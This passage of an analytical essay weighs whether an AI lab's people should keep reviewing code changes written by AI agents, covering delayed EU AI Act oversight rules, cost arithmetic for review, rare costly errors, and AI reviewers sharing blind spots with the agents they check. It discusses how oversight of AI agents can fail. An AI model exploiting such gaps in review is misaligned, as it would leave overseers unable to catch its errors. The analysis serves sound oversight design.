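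Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

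Article 14 of the EU AI Act may never apply to the agents that a lab uses for its own research. The Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Pistillo describes whether it applies to AI used only inside a company as an open question. A coding agent that the lab also sells to customers would be harder to exclude as a pure research tool. Even if the Act covered that agent, Article 14 would apply only if the agent counted as high-risk.

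### Whether to stop reviewing when people add almost nothing

If reviewers still catch planted errors at their usual rate but have found almost nothing in real work for a year, there is a good case for letting them stop reviewing most changes. In the 1,000-change example with better AI, careful review takes 44 more hours a month than it saves. People could spend that time choosing experiments or examining the few changes that could ruin a training run. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main reason for using agents, their ability to work autonomously.

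Dropping an empty approval would also be more honest. The lab would then have to show that its agents and automated checks were safe without human approval, and it couldn't blame a reviewer who had little chance of noticing a problem.

The argument for continuing careful review is that a few rare errors may do most of the harm. In the earlier calculation, an error that wastes 50,000 hours reached the reviewer about once in 200,000 changes. A lab that merges 1,000 changes a month would face one about every 17 years, and a lab that merges 8,000 a month would face one about every two years. Carefully reviewing 200,000 changes at three minutes each takes 10,000 hours. A reviewer with a 30% chance of catching the error would save 15,000 hours on average, so the review would be worthwhile even if it found nothing else.

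Review also keeps people familiar with the code. Mitchell and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument, known as the irony of automation, that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it fails. A lab that stopped all review couldn't immediately restore its reviewers' skills if a new model turned out to be flawed.

Rare errors justify keeping review only if reviewers would catch them. At a catch rate of 3%, a reviewer would miss the 50,000-hour error 97% of the time. A low catch rate is therefore a reason to fix review or stop relying on it, and keeping the approval button would do neither. If the catch rate is high, a lab can more safely stop reviewing low-risk changes, provided people still read enough of them to stay familiar with the code.

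### Whether AI reviewers can take over

Some of the work could go to AI reviewers instead. They can read every line of every change without getting tired, and in recent benchmark tests they missed about 1% of buggy programs. Their catch rate is also easier to measure. A lab could give an AI reviewer 1,000 planted errors in an afternoon and estimate its catch rate to within about three percentage points. Testing human reviewers on the same number would take more than three years at 26 a month.

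The main objection is that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the agent that wrote the code, especially if both run on the same model. Suppose ten errors get past the lab's first AI reviewer. A second AI reviewer that catches 80% of errors overall might catch only one of these, because it has the same blind spots as the first, whereas a person who catches 30% would catch three. Using another company's model, or giving the AI reviewer written rules about the lab's data, could remove some of the shared blind spots, but not necessarily all.

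Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that better alignment, meaning training that makes AI systems do what people intend, will remove most of the need for human oversight. They argue that this training often relies on human preferences, and people tend to prefer fluent, confident answers even when those answers make them less sceptical. They also think some failures are unavoidable in systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs. These are good reasons to doubt that errors will disappear, but they don't show that a person would catch more of them than a second AI reviewer.

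A lab can test what a person would add beyond a second AI reviewer by giving both the same planted errors, all of which its existing checks missed, and counting the ones that only the person catches. But the lab can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, so the test can't show which of them would be more likely to notice a new kind.
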